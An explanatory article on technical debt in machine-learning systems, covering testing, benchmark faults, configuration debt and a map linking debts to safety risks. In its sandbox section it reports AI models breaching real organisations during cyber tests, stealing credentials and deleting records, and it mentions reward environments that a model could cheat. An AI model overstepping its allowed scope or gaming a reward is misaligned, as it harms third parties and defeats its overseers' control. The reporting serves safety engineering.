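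Calculating a better metric takes little work, but a model trained for the old one may need retraining, and earlier comparisons between models may no longer hold. Meanwhile, engineers can spend months raising accuracy from 98.9% to 99.1% without helping anyone.

### What to test besides code

Developers cannot state in advance everything a learned model should do, so testing its code is not enough. Breck and colleagues compare training to compilation, which turns source code into a runnable program. In machine learning, the source is both code and data, so the data need tests too.

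One such test checks data against a schema, the kind of written list of expectations that would have caught the bank's renamed field. The schema can also include common-sense limits, such as one to ten feet for an adult's height. Breck and colleagues suggest writing some of these expectations before looking at the data, because people who look first tend to accept whatever they find.

The code that calculates a model's inputs needs its own tests. Suppose a bank's program counts refunds as purchases. The same mistake affects the training data and the test data, so the model's test score does not reveal it. A test with three invented transactions, including a refund, and a known total would find the error.

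Training code is harder to test because a full run is slow. Breck and colleagues found that training a model for a single step on random data catches many mistakes in using libraries. Developers can also check that the error falls over the first few steps, or that the model can memorise a handful of examples. If it cannot, something is probably wrong with the way it learns. Breck and colleagues advise against comparing a partly trained model with a saved copy, because such tests break often and the cause of a failure is hard to find.

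**Unfamiliar inputs** need separate test cases, because test data from the same source as the training data have the same gaps. Tukur and colleagues describe a model that classifies messages by mood and fails on new slang, because its tests contain only standard dictionary words. Simon and colleagues mention models trained on city scenes that fail in the countryside. A team with data from ten hospitals can train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat this with each hospital in turn. This usually predicts how well the model will work at an eleventh hospital better than testing on a random sample from all ten.

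**Performance for one group** can fall sharply while overall performance improves. Suppose users in one country make up 1% of all users, and accuracy for them drops from 90% to 45%. If accuracy for everyone else rises by 1.5 percentage points, overall accuracy still rises by about one point. Breck and colleagues suggest limiting both each group's error rate (for example, to below 5%) and how much it can rise from the previous version (for example, by no more than one percentage point).

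A small group may not have enough test cases to support such a limit. Two errors in 50 cases give an observed error rate of 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%. Even with no errors, a team needs at least 59 cases before it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. A team with only 20 cases should record the group as untested instead of passing it.

**Resistance to manipulation** depends on a model's worst cases, which an average score can hide. Suppose a bank's model catches 980 of 1,000 past frauds. The 20 it missed might all be payments that a criminal had split into small amounts. If other criminals discover this, they will split their payments too, and the share of fraud that the model misses could rise from 2% to nearly 100%. The bank can test for this weakness by splitting the payments in frauds that the model caught and running them through it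 again. These tests cover only tricks that someone has already thought of, which is one reason to use red teams, people who search for new ways to make a system fail.

### Scoring a system with the ML Test Score

Breck and colleagues turned their advice into a checklist of 28 tests. They drew it from Google's experience with systems such as the prediction of clicks on advertisements, and interviewed the maintainers of 36 systems to check it. There are seven tests in each of four areas:

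- Data: the schema and the tests of input code, for example, as well as privacy controls and a check that every input is useful enough to justify its cost.
- Model development: comparison with a simpler model, the effect of a model's age on its predictions, and performance by group.
- Infrastructure: a full run of the pipeline from raw data to predictions, a trial of each new model on a small share of live traffic, and a way to return to the previous model.
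- Monitoring: checks on the system once it is in use, such as comparing live inputs with the schema.

A test earns half a point if the team runs it by hand and records the result, and a full point if it runs automatically and repeatedly. The points are added within each area, and the lowest of the four totals is the score for the whole system. Here is how an imaginary fraud detector might do:

| Area | Automatic tests | Tests by hand | Tests not done | Points |
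|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Model development | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Infrastructure | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

The bank has earned 13 of 28 possible points, but its overall score is 0.5, the score of its weakest area, monitoring. Automating the three manual tests in model development would raise that area to 5.0 without changing the overall score, while automating the one monitoring test would double the overall score to 1.0. The rule is meant to focus effort on the weakest area, on the reasoning that careful work before release does not make up for failing to notice a renamed field afterwards.

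Every test has the same weight in the score, so being able to add new inputs quickly counts as much as having privacy controls, although Breck and colleagues write that privacy should always come first when the two conflict. A team can also earn a full point with a badly designed test. The score is a reasonable guide to where testing is missing, but a system that scores 2.0 is not necessarily twice as safe as one that scores 1.0.

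Google's own teams had a lot of test debt. In a survey of several dozen teams, no more than 80% used any one test on the list, though at least half had done some work towards most of the tests. This shows that the tests are practical, but not that teams with higher scores have fewer failures.

### Testing systems built on language models

The checklist is meant for teams that train their own models, usually on a continuous stream of new data. A company that builds a support assistant on somebody else's language model cannot check how the supplier trained it. It can still compare the assistant with something simpler, such as a search page for its help articles, and measure the quality of answers in each language its customers use. It can also try each new prompt on a few customers first. But it may be unable to return to the previous version if the supplier has withdrawn the old model.

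Teams also need to run each saved request repeatedly when they test a language model, because the same request can produce different answers. An assistant that handles a request correctly 90% of the time will usually pass a single test. Ten runs have a 65% chance of producing at least one failure, and 30 runs have a 96% chance.

No checklist as detailed as the one from 2017 seems to have become standard for language models. Developers instead rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way to mark the answers. Benchmarks let people compare models from different companies on the same tasks, but a fault in a benchmark affects everyone who uses it.

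### Faulty tests in two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, measures how well models repair software. Each problem comes from a resolved issue report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, then writes a change. The change must pass tests that failed on the old code, without breaking tests that the old code passed. The model never sees either set of tests.

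The shortcut was to reuse tests that programmers had written to check one particular repair. Such a test may reject an equally good repair because it differs in a detail, such as the name of a new function. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a 2024 attempt to remove benchmark problems with this flaw. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

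In 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, the ones its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in the tests or description for 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). The tests for 49 problems (35.5%) were so narrow that they rejected many correct solutions. The tests for another 26 (18.8%) checked for features the description did not mention.

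It would be wrong to conclude that 59.4% of SWE-bench Verified is faulty. A test that rejects correct answers makes a problem look hard, so choosing problems that a strong model often fails will collect a large share of such tests. Nobody in this audit examined the other 362 problems. If a fraction p of those are faulty, the share for the whole benchmark is

(82 + 362 × p) / 500

If none of the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably are faulty, the overall fault rate is 16.4%, the lowest figure the audit supports. If 5% of them are faulty, the overall rate is 20%. It would reach 59.4% only if they were faulty as often as the problems o3 did not solve reliably. That is implausible for narrow tests, because o3 kept passing them. But tests can also be too lenient and accept a wrong repair. Those faults make a problem look easy, so most of them would be among the 362, where this audit could not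 find them.

The faults make high scores hard to interpret. If no correct repair could pass on any of the 82 problems, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. OpenAI describes the faulty problems as extremely difficult or impossible, so a higher score may be possible. It might mean that a model guessed the details the tests expected, or that it had seen the repair during training, which is known as contamination. OpenAI is building new evaluations free of contamination. Contamination raises scores and narrow tests lower them, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

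OpenAI advised developers to report results on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, for the time being. It then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. According to NeuronFeed's news summary *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, the estimate refers to the 731 tasks in the benchmark's public part. About 219 of those tasks would then be broken.

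SWE-bench Pro may be no better a test than SWE-bench Verified, and could be worse. The 30% figure for Pro covers all its public tasks, and the comparable figure for Verified is "at least 16.4%". The 59.4% figure isn't comparable because it covers only problems that o3 had trouble solving. OpenAI has an interest in the result because it sells models that these benchmarks rank. The first audit used six reviewers per problem, which makes the finding more credible, but an independent audit would be more convincing.

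These faults can affect safety as well as rankings. OpenAI uses measurements of its models' capabilities to make safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. If a test rejects correct work, a model appears less capable than it is, and the company may choose weaker safeguards than it would with an accurate measurement. Lenient tests would make a model appear more capable than it is and could persuade a customer to trust it with repairs it cannot make.

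The first audit took at least 828 reviews (138 problems with six reviewers each), on top of more than 5,000 in 2024. A team with its own tests can get useful information from far fewer reviews. It can start with the cases that a good model repeatedly fails, as OpenAI did, and add a random sample of the cases the model passes. If 59 randomly chosen passes contained no faulty test, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the passes were faulty. For SWE-bench Verified, that result would put the total, including the faulty problems found in the audit, at no more than about 100 out of 500.

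## Debts in architecture, configuration and operation

A model with good data, a sensible objective and thorough tests can still cause harm because of what surrounds it, such as its settings, the programs it can access and its documentation. Tukur and colleagues describe thirteen such debts in their classes for architecture, operation and documentation. Their review explains each debt with an example but does not estimate its cost.

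Five of the thirteen debts can clearly lead to harm: configuration debt, versioning debt, boundary erosion, requirement debt and documentation debt. The other eight mostly slow a team down, though two or three of them can hurt people in some circumstances.

### Configuration debt

A program's configuration is the set of values that people can change without rewriting its code. It may include how fast a model learns, the score at which it raises an alarm, and the internet addresses a machine may contact. Tukur and colleagues define configuration debt as settings that are poorly documented, inconsistent from place to place, or missing from version control (a system that stores every version of a file and records who changed it). They point out that settings govern an AI system's behaviour as much as code does.

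The debt usually starts with a good decision. A programmer at the bank moves the fraud model's alarm threshold out of the code and into a settings file, so that staff can adjust it without waiting for a new release. The bank requires a second programmer to review every change to the code, but nobody extends the rule to the settings file. Soon the bank has three copies of the file, one each for the developers' machines, the test system and the live system.

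Suppose the model scores each payment from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.80. Of about 45 fraudulent payments a day, 36 score above it. During a busy holiday week, investigators can't keep up with the false alarms, so an engineer raises the threshold in the live configuration file to 0.95. Only 15 of the fraudulent payments score above that. He means to change it back in January but forgets. The bank now misses 30 fraudulent payments a day instead of 9.

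The data, model and code have not changed since the bank tested them. Rerunning the tests doesn't reveal the problem because the test system reads its own copy of the settings file, where the threshold is still 0.80. The engineers may spend days looking for drift in the data before anyone opens the live file. The time they spend searching is interest on the debt. The principal is the work needed to put the settings under the same review and version control as the code.

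A typical sign of configuration debt is that the test and live systems produce different outputs from the same model and input. To check for it, a team can have the running system print the values it is using and compare them with the reviewed configuration file. Comparing the files alone is less reliable, because a value set on the machine can override the one in the file.

Access settings can cause harm even when no model is involved. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) describes how a misconfigured content management system exposed nearly 3,000 internal files at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in March 2026.

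### Why two training runs differ

Configuration debt also makes results hard to reproduce. In one of Tukur and colleagues' examples, a team cannot repeat a model's earlier accuracy because nobody logged the random seeds and other training settings. Training uses random numbers to set a model's starting values and shuffle the data. The program generates these numbers from the seed, so reusing the seed reproduces them.

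Suppose a hospital trains a model in March and again in June with the same code. It tries both models on the same 200 scans of diseased patients. The March model finds 180 of them and the June model only 168. Fortunately, the training program saved a record of each run:

| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 7 | 19 |
| Training data | Version 1 | Version 2, with 500 new scans |
| Image library | 4.1 | 4.2 |
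| Diseased scans found | 180 | 168 |

The engineers repeat the June run three times, each time restoring one item from March. The model finds 170 scans with the March seed, 169 with the March data and 179 with the March library. They also repeat the June run with five new seeds, and the model finds between 165 and 171. The gains of one or two scans could therefore be chance, but the gain of 11 with the March library probably isn't. According to its release notes, library 4.2 shrinks pictures by a new method, which turns out to blur small marks. The hospital adds a setting that specifies the old method, then retrains the model.

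The engineers needed every part of the record. Without the library version, they might not have known that the library had changed, since many programs install the latest one. Without the data version, they could not have ruled out the most obvious possible cause, the 500 new scans. Without the seed, they could not have repeated the March run to confirm the explanation.

Recording all this takes a few lines of code. If the hospital had recorded none of it, it would have to search for the library version and copy of the data it had used. With six possible versions and four undated copies, there would be 24 combinations to test. Running each with five seeds to average out chance would take 120 runs, or 20 days of continuous computing at four hours a run. If somebody had overwritten the March data, the search could not succeed.

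Changing one item at a time can mislead when two changes cause a problem only together. If the new library blurred only the new scans, restoring either the old library or the old data would fix the problem. Testing all eight combinations of the three items would show that the problem requires both changes.

Even with a complete record, repeating a training run may not give identical results. Computers round after each addition, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) can differ in the last digit, and graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order. Training can magnify these differences. A team should expect the results of a repeated run to fall within the usual spread between runs, and investigate when they don't.

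Failing to record data and library versions is also versioning debt. The overlap matters little in practice because saving one record of those versions fixes both debts. But versioning debt creates a further danger when a team needs to undo a release quickly.

Suppose the bank's previous fraud model scored payments from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 80, and the new one scores them from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.80. The new model performs badly, so the engineers restore the old model but leave the new threshold in place. Almost every payment scores above 0.80 on the old scale, so the bank blocks nearly all of its 16,000 payments a day. To undo a release safely, the bank has to store the model as one set with its settings, its libraries and the code that prepares its inputs. It should also practise restoring the set before an emergency.

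### Boundary erosion

Boundary erosion is the loss of separation between parts of a system. Tukur and colleagues give the example of a debugging script that puts values directly into a model's inner layers instead of using its normal inputs. When developers later change the model, the script breaks the pipeline. The result in that example is extra maintenance work, but the harm can be greater if the lost separation was there to contain a failure.

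Suppose the bank's fraud model only sends alarms to a separate program, which blocks the cards but stops after 400 in a day and calls an employee. On a normal day the program receives about 350 alarms, about 320 of them false. On the day the payments team renames a field, 200 more false alarms bring the total to about 550. The program stops at 400, and the employee finds the fault before another 150 customers have their cards blocked.

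Suppose an engineer had earlier let the model block cards directly because the separate program added a delay. On the day the field was renamed, the bank would have blocked all 550 cards. The model's errors would have been the same, but the harm would have been greater because nothing limited it.

This debt is hard to notice. The bank's payments would run faster after the change and might run well for months, because the limit matters only when something else fails. A team has to look for lost limits deliberately. It can compare each component's actual permissions with the design, or cause a failure in a test copy and see how far the effects spread.

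### Test environments with an open connection

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which a program can run without affecting anything outside. AI companies use sandboxes to test whether new models can carry out cyberattacks. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, a model has to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. To measure what the model can do, the companies often remove the safeguards that would normally block such behaviour, so the sandbox has to provide much of the protection.

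On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that this protection had failed. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had stated in its instructions for the exercises that there was no internet access, but the environments, supplied by a testing company called Irregular, had a working connection. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies and writes that neither knew about it until the July review.

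One of the exercises had a second fault, which was that its invented target had the same name as a real website. In four runs, the model attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, a malicious software package was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials then leaked. In the third exercise, the model broke into a company's web application. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions.

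Anthropic's first search missed some runs with internet access. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, and added that the attack on the similarly named company had included deleting records. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It also withdrew its July judgement that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, and now faults the models' behaviour too. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

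Meta's disclosure followed on 5 August, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). In a statement reported by Reuters and carried in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access during testing. The model then exploited a security flaw in a third party's service. The article cites the technology publication The Information as reporting that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the other company's internal environment. Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Financial Express' *How Meta's AI breached a real-world corporate network* reports that Meta promised a full explanation once it had gathered the facts.

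Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that internet access was unintentionally available and that the exercise whose invented name matched a real website affected several customers. The company had checked the name when it built the exercise but missed the real website, which was not widely known. It disabled the exercise, reviewed its logs and had the affected organisations notified. It plans to agree and document each exercise's set-up with customers, and to check invented names again before every run, because people register new websites all the time.

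Anthropic described its changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It paused its outside cyber evaluations and resumed them under new rules for the companies that run them:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation.
- The tester checks that the exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its intended target may look for another.
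- The instructions define which targets are in scope and forbid internet access, instead of stating that there is none.
- A monitor follows each run, and ends it and alerts a person if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

For its own tests, Anthropic added a program that blocks suspicious actions before they take effect. It also moved high-risk internal sandboxes to stronger isolation. While checking its recent internal evaluations, it found other misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

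Trying to contact an outside address from inside the sandbox would reveal an open connection before the first run, and takes much less work than reading transcripts afterwards. Irregular writes that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that rate, reading 1,000 random transcripts would give at most a 10% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance would require reading about 30,000.

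### Debt or a single mistake

An open connection can be a one-time mistake. It is better described as debt if it came from a shortcut that people kept relying on, such as never checking the connection. Closing the connection is enough to correct a one-time mistake, but if the check is still missing, the next environment may have the same fault.

Four kinds of evidence would help to decide. The change history of the network settings would show whether somebody opened a closed environment by accident or whether environments started open and staff had to remember to close them. Either is possible, because Irregular sometimes provides internet access on purpose to make an exercise realistic. The original agreement between the companies would show whether anyone had written down who was responsible for isolation. Old task lists and messages would show whether an engineer had suggested an automatic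 check that the company then put off. A count of the environments with the same fault would also help, because one faulty environment is easier to explain as a slip than ten.

The published accounts answer only part of this, and they are hard to reconcile on the number of faulty exercises. Irregular writes that the issue came from a single scenario, but Anthropic writes that each of its three July incidents involved a different one. Irregular may be referring only to the exercise with the matching name. If several exercises had open connections, however, a single slip is a less likely explanation.

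The missing check looks more like debt than the open connection does. The known incidents occurred from January to July and involved more than one customer, and no one responsible noticed them. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence. In April it had begun a company-wide security effort that included blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, but it writes that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. So Anthropic knew the remedy but had not applied it to these evaluations.

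Nobody has shown that leaving the check out saved effort. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which could tempt a team to skip steps, but neither company reports that this happened. Unlike the twelve copies of a tax rate, the missing check did not cause regular extra work. It is closer to a contingent liability in the Dagstuhl sense, because it created no work until Anthropic had to stop its evaluations and search hundreds of millions of transcripts.

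The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the problem lay in the supply chain for evaluations rather than in independent model failures. Meta had the same trouble with the same supplier, which supports this view, and CyberScoop, a news site, reports that Irregular also tested unreleased models from OpenAI. But a company that hires a supplier is still responsible for checking. In the letter, the senator questions Meta's own containment, its monitoring and its rules for approving tests with weaker safeguards. A debt list should have two linked entries for the case, one for the missing written set-up and one for the missing connection test, each with an owner at both companies.

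Anthropic's August report describes a clearer case of debt, in the company's reinforcement learning systems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Each task, together with the program that scores it, is called an environment. By spring 2026, the company was adding environments faster than it could check them. It also found that a fraction of training runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it might teach a model to hide how it reaches its answers. Engineers traced the accident to several misconfigurations, and while doing so found other problems caused by "messy code accumulating over time".

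In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the system around an agreed specification. Every environment that needed fixing had to pass a new review before it could return to training. In terms of technical debt, the shortcut was adding environments without adequate checks, the interest was the growing queue of warnings that people had to judge, and the month of rebuilding was a large part of the principal.

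During that month, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems that included misconfiguration, broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat. The figure is self-reported and doesn't separate configuration errors from the other problems. It may also undercount faulty environments, because some faults escaped detection and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

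### How requirement and documentation debt travel

Requirement debt arises when nobody has stated clearly what a system must do, and documentation debt arises when records are missing or out of date. Both tend to cause problems for people far removed from those who incurred them. Bogner and colleagues found requirement debt in four of their 21 studies and documentation debt in six, shares similar to those in the 2026 review.

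Suppose the hospital never tells its developers that missed illnesses matter most, so they train the model to make as few errors as possible. The testers check accuracy because that was the developers' goal. The model passes, and the hospital takes this as evidence that it got what it wanted. The missing requirement has now affected the objective, the metric and the tests, and correcting only one of them will leave the others wrong.

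Documentation debt can also lead a team to undo a repair. Suppose doctors notice the missed cases, and the developers lower the threshold so that the model finds 90 of every 100 ill patients instead of 40, although this lowers its accuracy. They don't record why they made the change. Two years later, a new team inherits the model, finds that the old threshold was more accurate and restores it. The accuracy in the hospital's monthly report improves, but missed illnesses rise from 10 to 60 in every 10,000 patients.

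A note beside the threshold might have prevented this, but the new team might not have read it. A safer option is an automatic test that fails if the model finds fewer than, say, 85% of ill patients. The test would have stopped the new team even if they didn't know the history, and they could then have read the note to learn the reason for the requirement.

In an example from Tukur and colleagues, an engineer tries to repeat a training run but can't find a record of how the original developers normalised the data, or put input values on a common scale. The resulting model behaves inconsistently. A model trained on pictures with brightness values from 0 to 1 may make useless predictions if the live system sends it values from 0 to 255, even though each picture is still valid input.

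A record can also be wrong, which may be worse than having none. According to the written instructions for the cyber evaluations, the environment had no internet access, so anyone who read them to learn how it worked would have had no reason to test the connection.

A team can find missing requirements by asking why each objective, metric and threshold is set as it is, and who needs it that way. An answer such as "It was like that when we arrived" is a sign of debt. The team can find missing documentation by asking a capable engineer from another team to rebuild the model from the written records, and noting every question the engineer has to ask, since each one shows a gap in the records.

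### The other eight debts

The remaining debts are easier to describe briefly:

| Debt | Typical shortcut | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumbled model architecture | Joining parts of neural networks left over from different experiments | Training is unstable, and nobody knows why a layer is there | Remove one part at a time and retrain |
| Architectural debt | Putting input preparation, prediction and monitoring in one script | Small changes require large rewrites | Count the components that each recent change affected |
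| Compatibility debt | Staying with an old toolkit or model format | The team keeps postponing upgrades | Load and run the model with current versions in a test copy |
| Abstraction debt | Creating a shared template for models without defining what each part must do | A new feature means editing nearly every model | Run the same tests on every model that uses the template |
| Defect debt | Postponing the repair of a known bug | The same complaint returns, or other code works around the bug | Review the age and worst consequence of each open bug |
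| Process debt | Releasing models by hand | Results depend on who does the release | Ask another employee to follow the written steps |
| Build debt | Leaving library versions out of the release files | The program works for its developers but fails in service | Rebuild it on a clean machine and compare the versions |
| Social debt | Changing shared data or rules without agreeing who needs to know | Teams disagree about who is responsible | Ask each team separately what it expects of the others |

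Some of these categories overlap. Tukur and colleagues give settings written directly into the code as an example of architectural debt, but a team could just as easily call them configuration debt. They also use "design debt" and "architectural debt" to mean the same thing.

Recupito, Pecorelli and colleagues (2024) surveyed 53 practitioners for *Technical Debt in AI-Enabled Systems*. They asked about nine debts in code and architecture, most of which concern code and the links between models. The practitioners thought a jumbled model architecture could make code hard to maintain. They considered the nine debts uncommon but severe, and mostly looked for them by hand.

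Recupito and colleagues suggest that practitioners underestimate how common these debts are because they have no automatic way to find them. That is plausible, but the debts may instead be uncommon, and asking people's opinions can't settle which is true. Recupito and colleagues also cite Jebnoun and colleagues, who compared deep-learning projects with other software and found signs of poor code about as often in both. By contrast, studies of code comments found that developers admitted more debt in machine-learning projects. These developers may write worse code in ways the comparison didn't measure, or they may be more candid.

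Defect debt can be dangerous when a bug makes a safety check fail silently. In Tukur and colleagues' example, the program that prepares a model's inputs occasionally produces NaN ("not a number"). The team puts off the repair, the fault becomes more frequent, and training eventually fails at a critical moment. A failure in the live system could be worse. In most programming languages, checking whether NaN is greater than another number always returns false. If the bank's model produces NaN as the score for a payment, the score is not treated as greater than 0.80, and the bank approves the payment. This bug may not count as debt in the narrow sense, but it should be near the top of the bank's repair list.

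Process debt gets worse as a release acquires more steps. If an employee performs each of 12 steps correctly 99% of the time, and mistakes are independent, about one release in nine will contain a mistake. The risk is probably higher in an emergency. Tukur and colleagues describe a team that made a mistake in a manual step while releasing an urgent fix and took its service offline.

Automation removes such slips but can repeat a bad instruction exactly. According to Shazhaev, Anthropic accidentally included the source code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, in a routine update five days after the leak of files in March 2026. Judging whether this was build debt requires the same kinds of evidence as in the case of the open sandboxes. A company can guard against this kind of accident by listing the files that belong in a release and having the release program stop if it finds any others.

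## Tracing a debt to a safety hazard or a security vulnerability

Someone who finds a debt in a working system next has to work out what harm it could do. For this step, Tukur and colleagues offer a map that links debts to 18 safety and security "concerns". Each link is a claim that a debt causes the concern or makes it worse. There are six safety concerns:

| Safety concern | Linked debts |
|---|---|
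| Explainability and interpretability | Jumbled model architecture, overly simplified metrics, documentation debt |
| Robustness and reliability | Data debt, defect debt, test debt |
| Transparency and trustworthiness | Documentation debt, versioning debt, ethical debt |
| Bias and fairness | Algorithm debt, ethical debt, overly simplified metrics |
| Adversarial and poisoning attacks | Algorithm debt, correction cascades, entanglement |
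| Generalising to unfamiliar data | Pipeline jungle, prototype debt, overly simplified metrics |

There are twelve security concerns:

| Security concern | Linked debts |
|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | Undeclared consumers, configuration debt, glue code |
| Data integrity and validation | Data debt, hidden feedback loops, correction cascades |
| Security patches and updates | Unneeded dependencies, scattered libraries, compatibility debt, mixed languages |
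| Data privacy and confidentiality | Undeclared consumers, glue code, oversized files |
| Resilience to adversarial attacks | Algorithm debt, correction cascades, entanglement |
| Fail-safe mechanisms | Prototype debt, boundary erosion, jumbled model architecture |
| Interpretability and transparency | Jumbled model architecture, overly simplified metrics |
| Real-time security monitoring | Hidden feedback loops, prototype debt |
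| Access control and data protection | Undeclared consumers, glue code, oversized files |
| Vulnerabilities from complexity | Pipeline jungle, entanglement, configuration debt, mixed languages |
| Vulnerabilities from dependencies | Unneeded dependencies, compatibility debt |
| Ethical and bias-induced safety | Ethical debt, algorithm debt, overly simplified metrics |

The first table has 18 links and the second has 35, for a total of 53. Tukur and colleagues do not give these totals. These totals and the other link counts below come from adding up the tables' entries.

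### Uneven and missing links

Overly simplified metrics have five links, more than any other debt, although only 3 of the 60 studies report them. Data debt, which 27 studies report, has two links. Test debt, which 17 studies report, has one.

Part of the lead comes from double counting. Interpretability, adversarial attacks and bias each appear in both tables, so eight links are repeated. Counting each repeated link once leaves 45 links. Overly simplified metrics then have three, the same number as undeclared consumers, glue code and prototype debt. The number of links is therefore a poor guide to which debt is most dangerous.

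Eight debts have no links: requirement debt, architectural debt, duplicated model code, social debt, leftover debugging code, abstraction debt, process debt and build debt. Some of these omissions contradict the rest of the review. Tukur and colleagues write that the ten most reported debts are clearly connected with safety and security, but neither table includes three of them (requirement debt, architectural debt and duplicated model code). They also warn that leftover debugging code can expose patients' symptoms, but they do not link it to data privacy.

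Other debts appear under safety or security, but not both. Configuration debt appears only under security, though a wrong setting can do harm without an outside attacker, as happened with the open test environments. Versioning debt appears only under safety, though a missing version history can also hide data poisoning, as it could have with the delivery robots.

The numbers of links are also suspiciously regular. Every safety concern is linked to exactly three debts. In the review's written discussion of security, every concern is linked to exactly two, for a total of 24 links, and the table adds 11 more. This regularity suggests that the review gives a few leading examples for each concern and does not assess all 558 possible pairs of its 31 debts and 18 concerns. A missing link therefore does not mean that a debt is harmless.

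### Concerns that are neither hazards nor vulnerabilities

The review's abstract describes the concerns as "6 safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities", but few of them fit either description. The review lists adversarial attacks under safety, although Tukur and colleagues define security as protection against such attacks. It puts fail-safe mechanisms under security, but a machine that fails to stop after a fault is dangerous even without an attack. It also counts data privacy and access control as separate concerns while linking both to the same three debts.

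Many entries name something a system might lack, either a protection (such as access control, security updates or monitoring) or a quality (such as robustness, interpretability or transparency). To use such an entry, a team has to turn it into a statement about its own system. "Fail-safe mechanisms" might become the hazard "the robot arm keeps moving after its position sensor fails". "Security patches and updates" might become the vulnerability "our server opens customers' pictures with a library that has a known flaw".

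Bias can produce a safety hazard or a security vulnerability. A model that refuses too many creditworthy applicants from one district is a safety hazard. If the same model is too generous to another district, applicants can give a false address there, which is a security vulnerability. Listing bias in both tables is reasonable, but the two entries would need different debts and explanations, and both list the same debts.

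*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by recording the subject of a risk separately from whether it is intentional. It collects 1,612 descriptions of risks from 65 published classifications and sorts them into seven domains. Attacks on AI systems are under privacy and security, lack of interpretability is under system safety and failures, and discrimination has its own domain. The repository also records whether the source presented each risk as intentional (34%), unintentional (35%) or not clearly either (31%). Dividing all the risks into accidents and attacks would therefore have meant guessing for almost a third of them. The percentages count published descriptions of risks, not how often anything goes wrong.

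### How the authors chose the links

The links in the map rest on Tukur and colleagues' own reasoning. They took the safety concerns mainly from four earlier works that are not among their 60 studies. In their method section, they explain how they coded the types of debt but not how they matched those types to the concerns. They explain each link in a sentence or so and cite no source for it. They also don't estimate how likely or severe any of the harms would be, or compare the map with a record of real incidents.

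Some of the explanations are convincing, such as the one that connects scattered libraries with missed security updates, but others are weak. For example, Tukur and colleagues link overly simplified metrics to interpretability because a misleading score makes a model's performance harder to interpret. But a metric that hides missed illnesses doesn't make the model's decisions harder to explain.

A mapping drawn by reasoning about causes can help researchers decide what to investigate, but it cannot confirm that those causes operate. Tukur and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they conclude that their mapping "confirms" that debts are systemic vulnerabilities.

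Incident records could test the link between technical debt and harm. According to Slattery and colleagues, the AI Incident Database has more than 3,000 cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. But a report of harm may not identify the shortcut behind it. Even the long public accounts of the open test environments left it unclear how much of the cause was debt.

Researchers would also need to know how common each kind of debt is in systems that had no incident. Suppose investigators find that 30 of 100 systems that had incidents lacked certain tests. If 30% of comparable systems without incidents also lack those tests, the finding is no evidence that missing tests make incidents more likely. If only 10% lack them, the finding is fairly strong evidence.

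### Debt and security in ordinary software

Researchers have looked for a statistical connection between debt and security in ordinary software, mostly in Java programs. For *On the capacity of Technical Debt to indicate security issues*, Apostolidis, Siavvas and colleagues started with the 500 most-starred Java projects on GitHub and kept the 414 that their tools could analyse without errors or warnings. These projects contained 783,486 classes, the units that make up a Java program.

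The researchers measured debt with a program that estimates the probability that a class is high in technical debt. The program had been trained on 18,857 classes from 25 projects, including 1,283 labeled high in debt because three separate tools had all rated them that way. The researchers measured security with static analysis, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. They combined the numbers of alerts per thousand lines into a Security Index from 0 to 1, where a higher score means better security.

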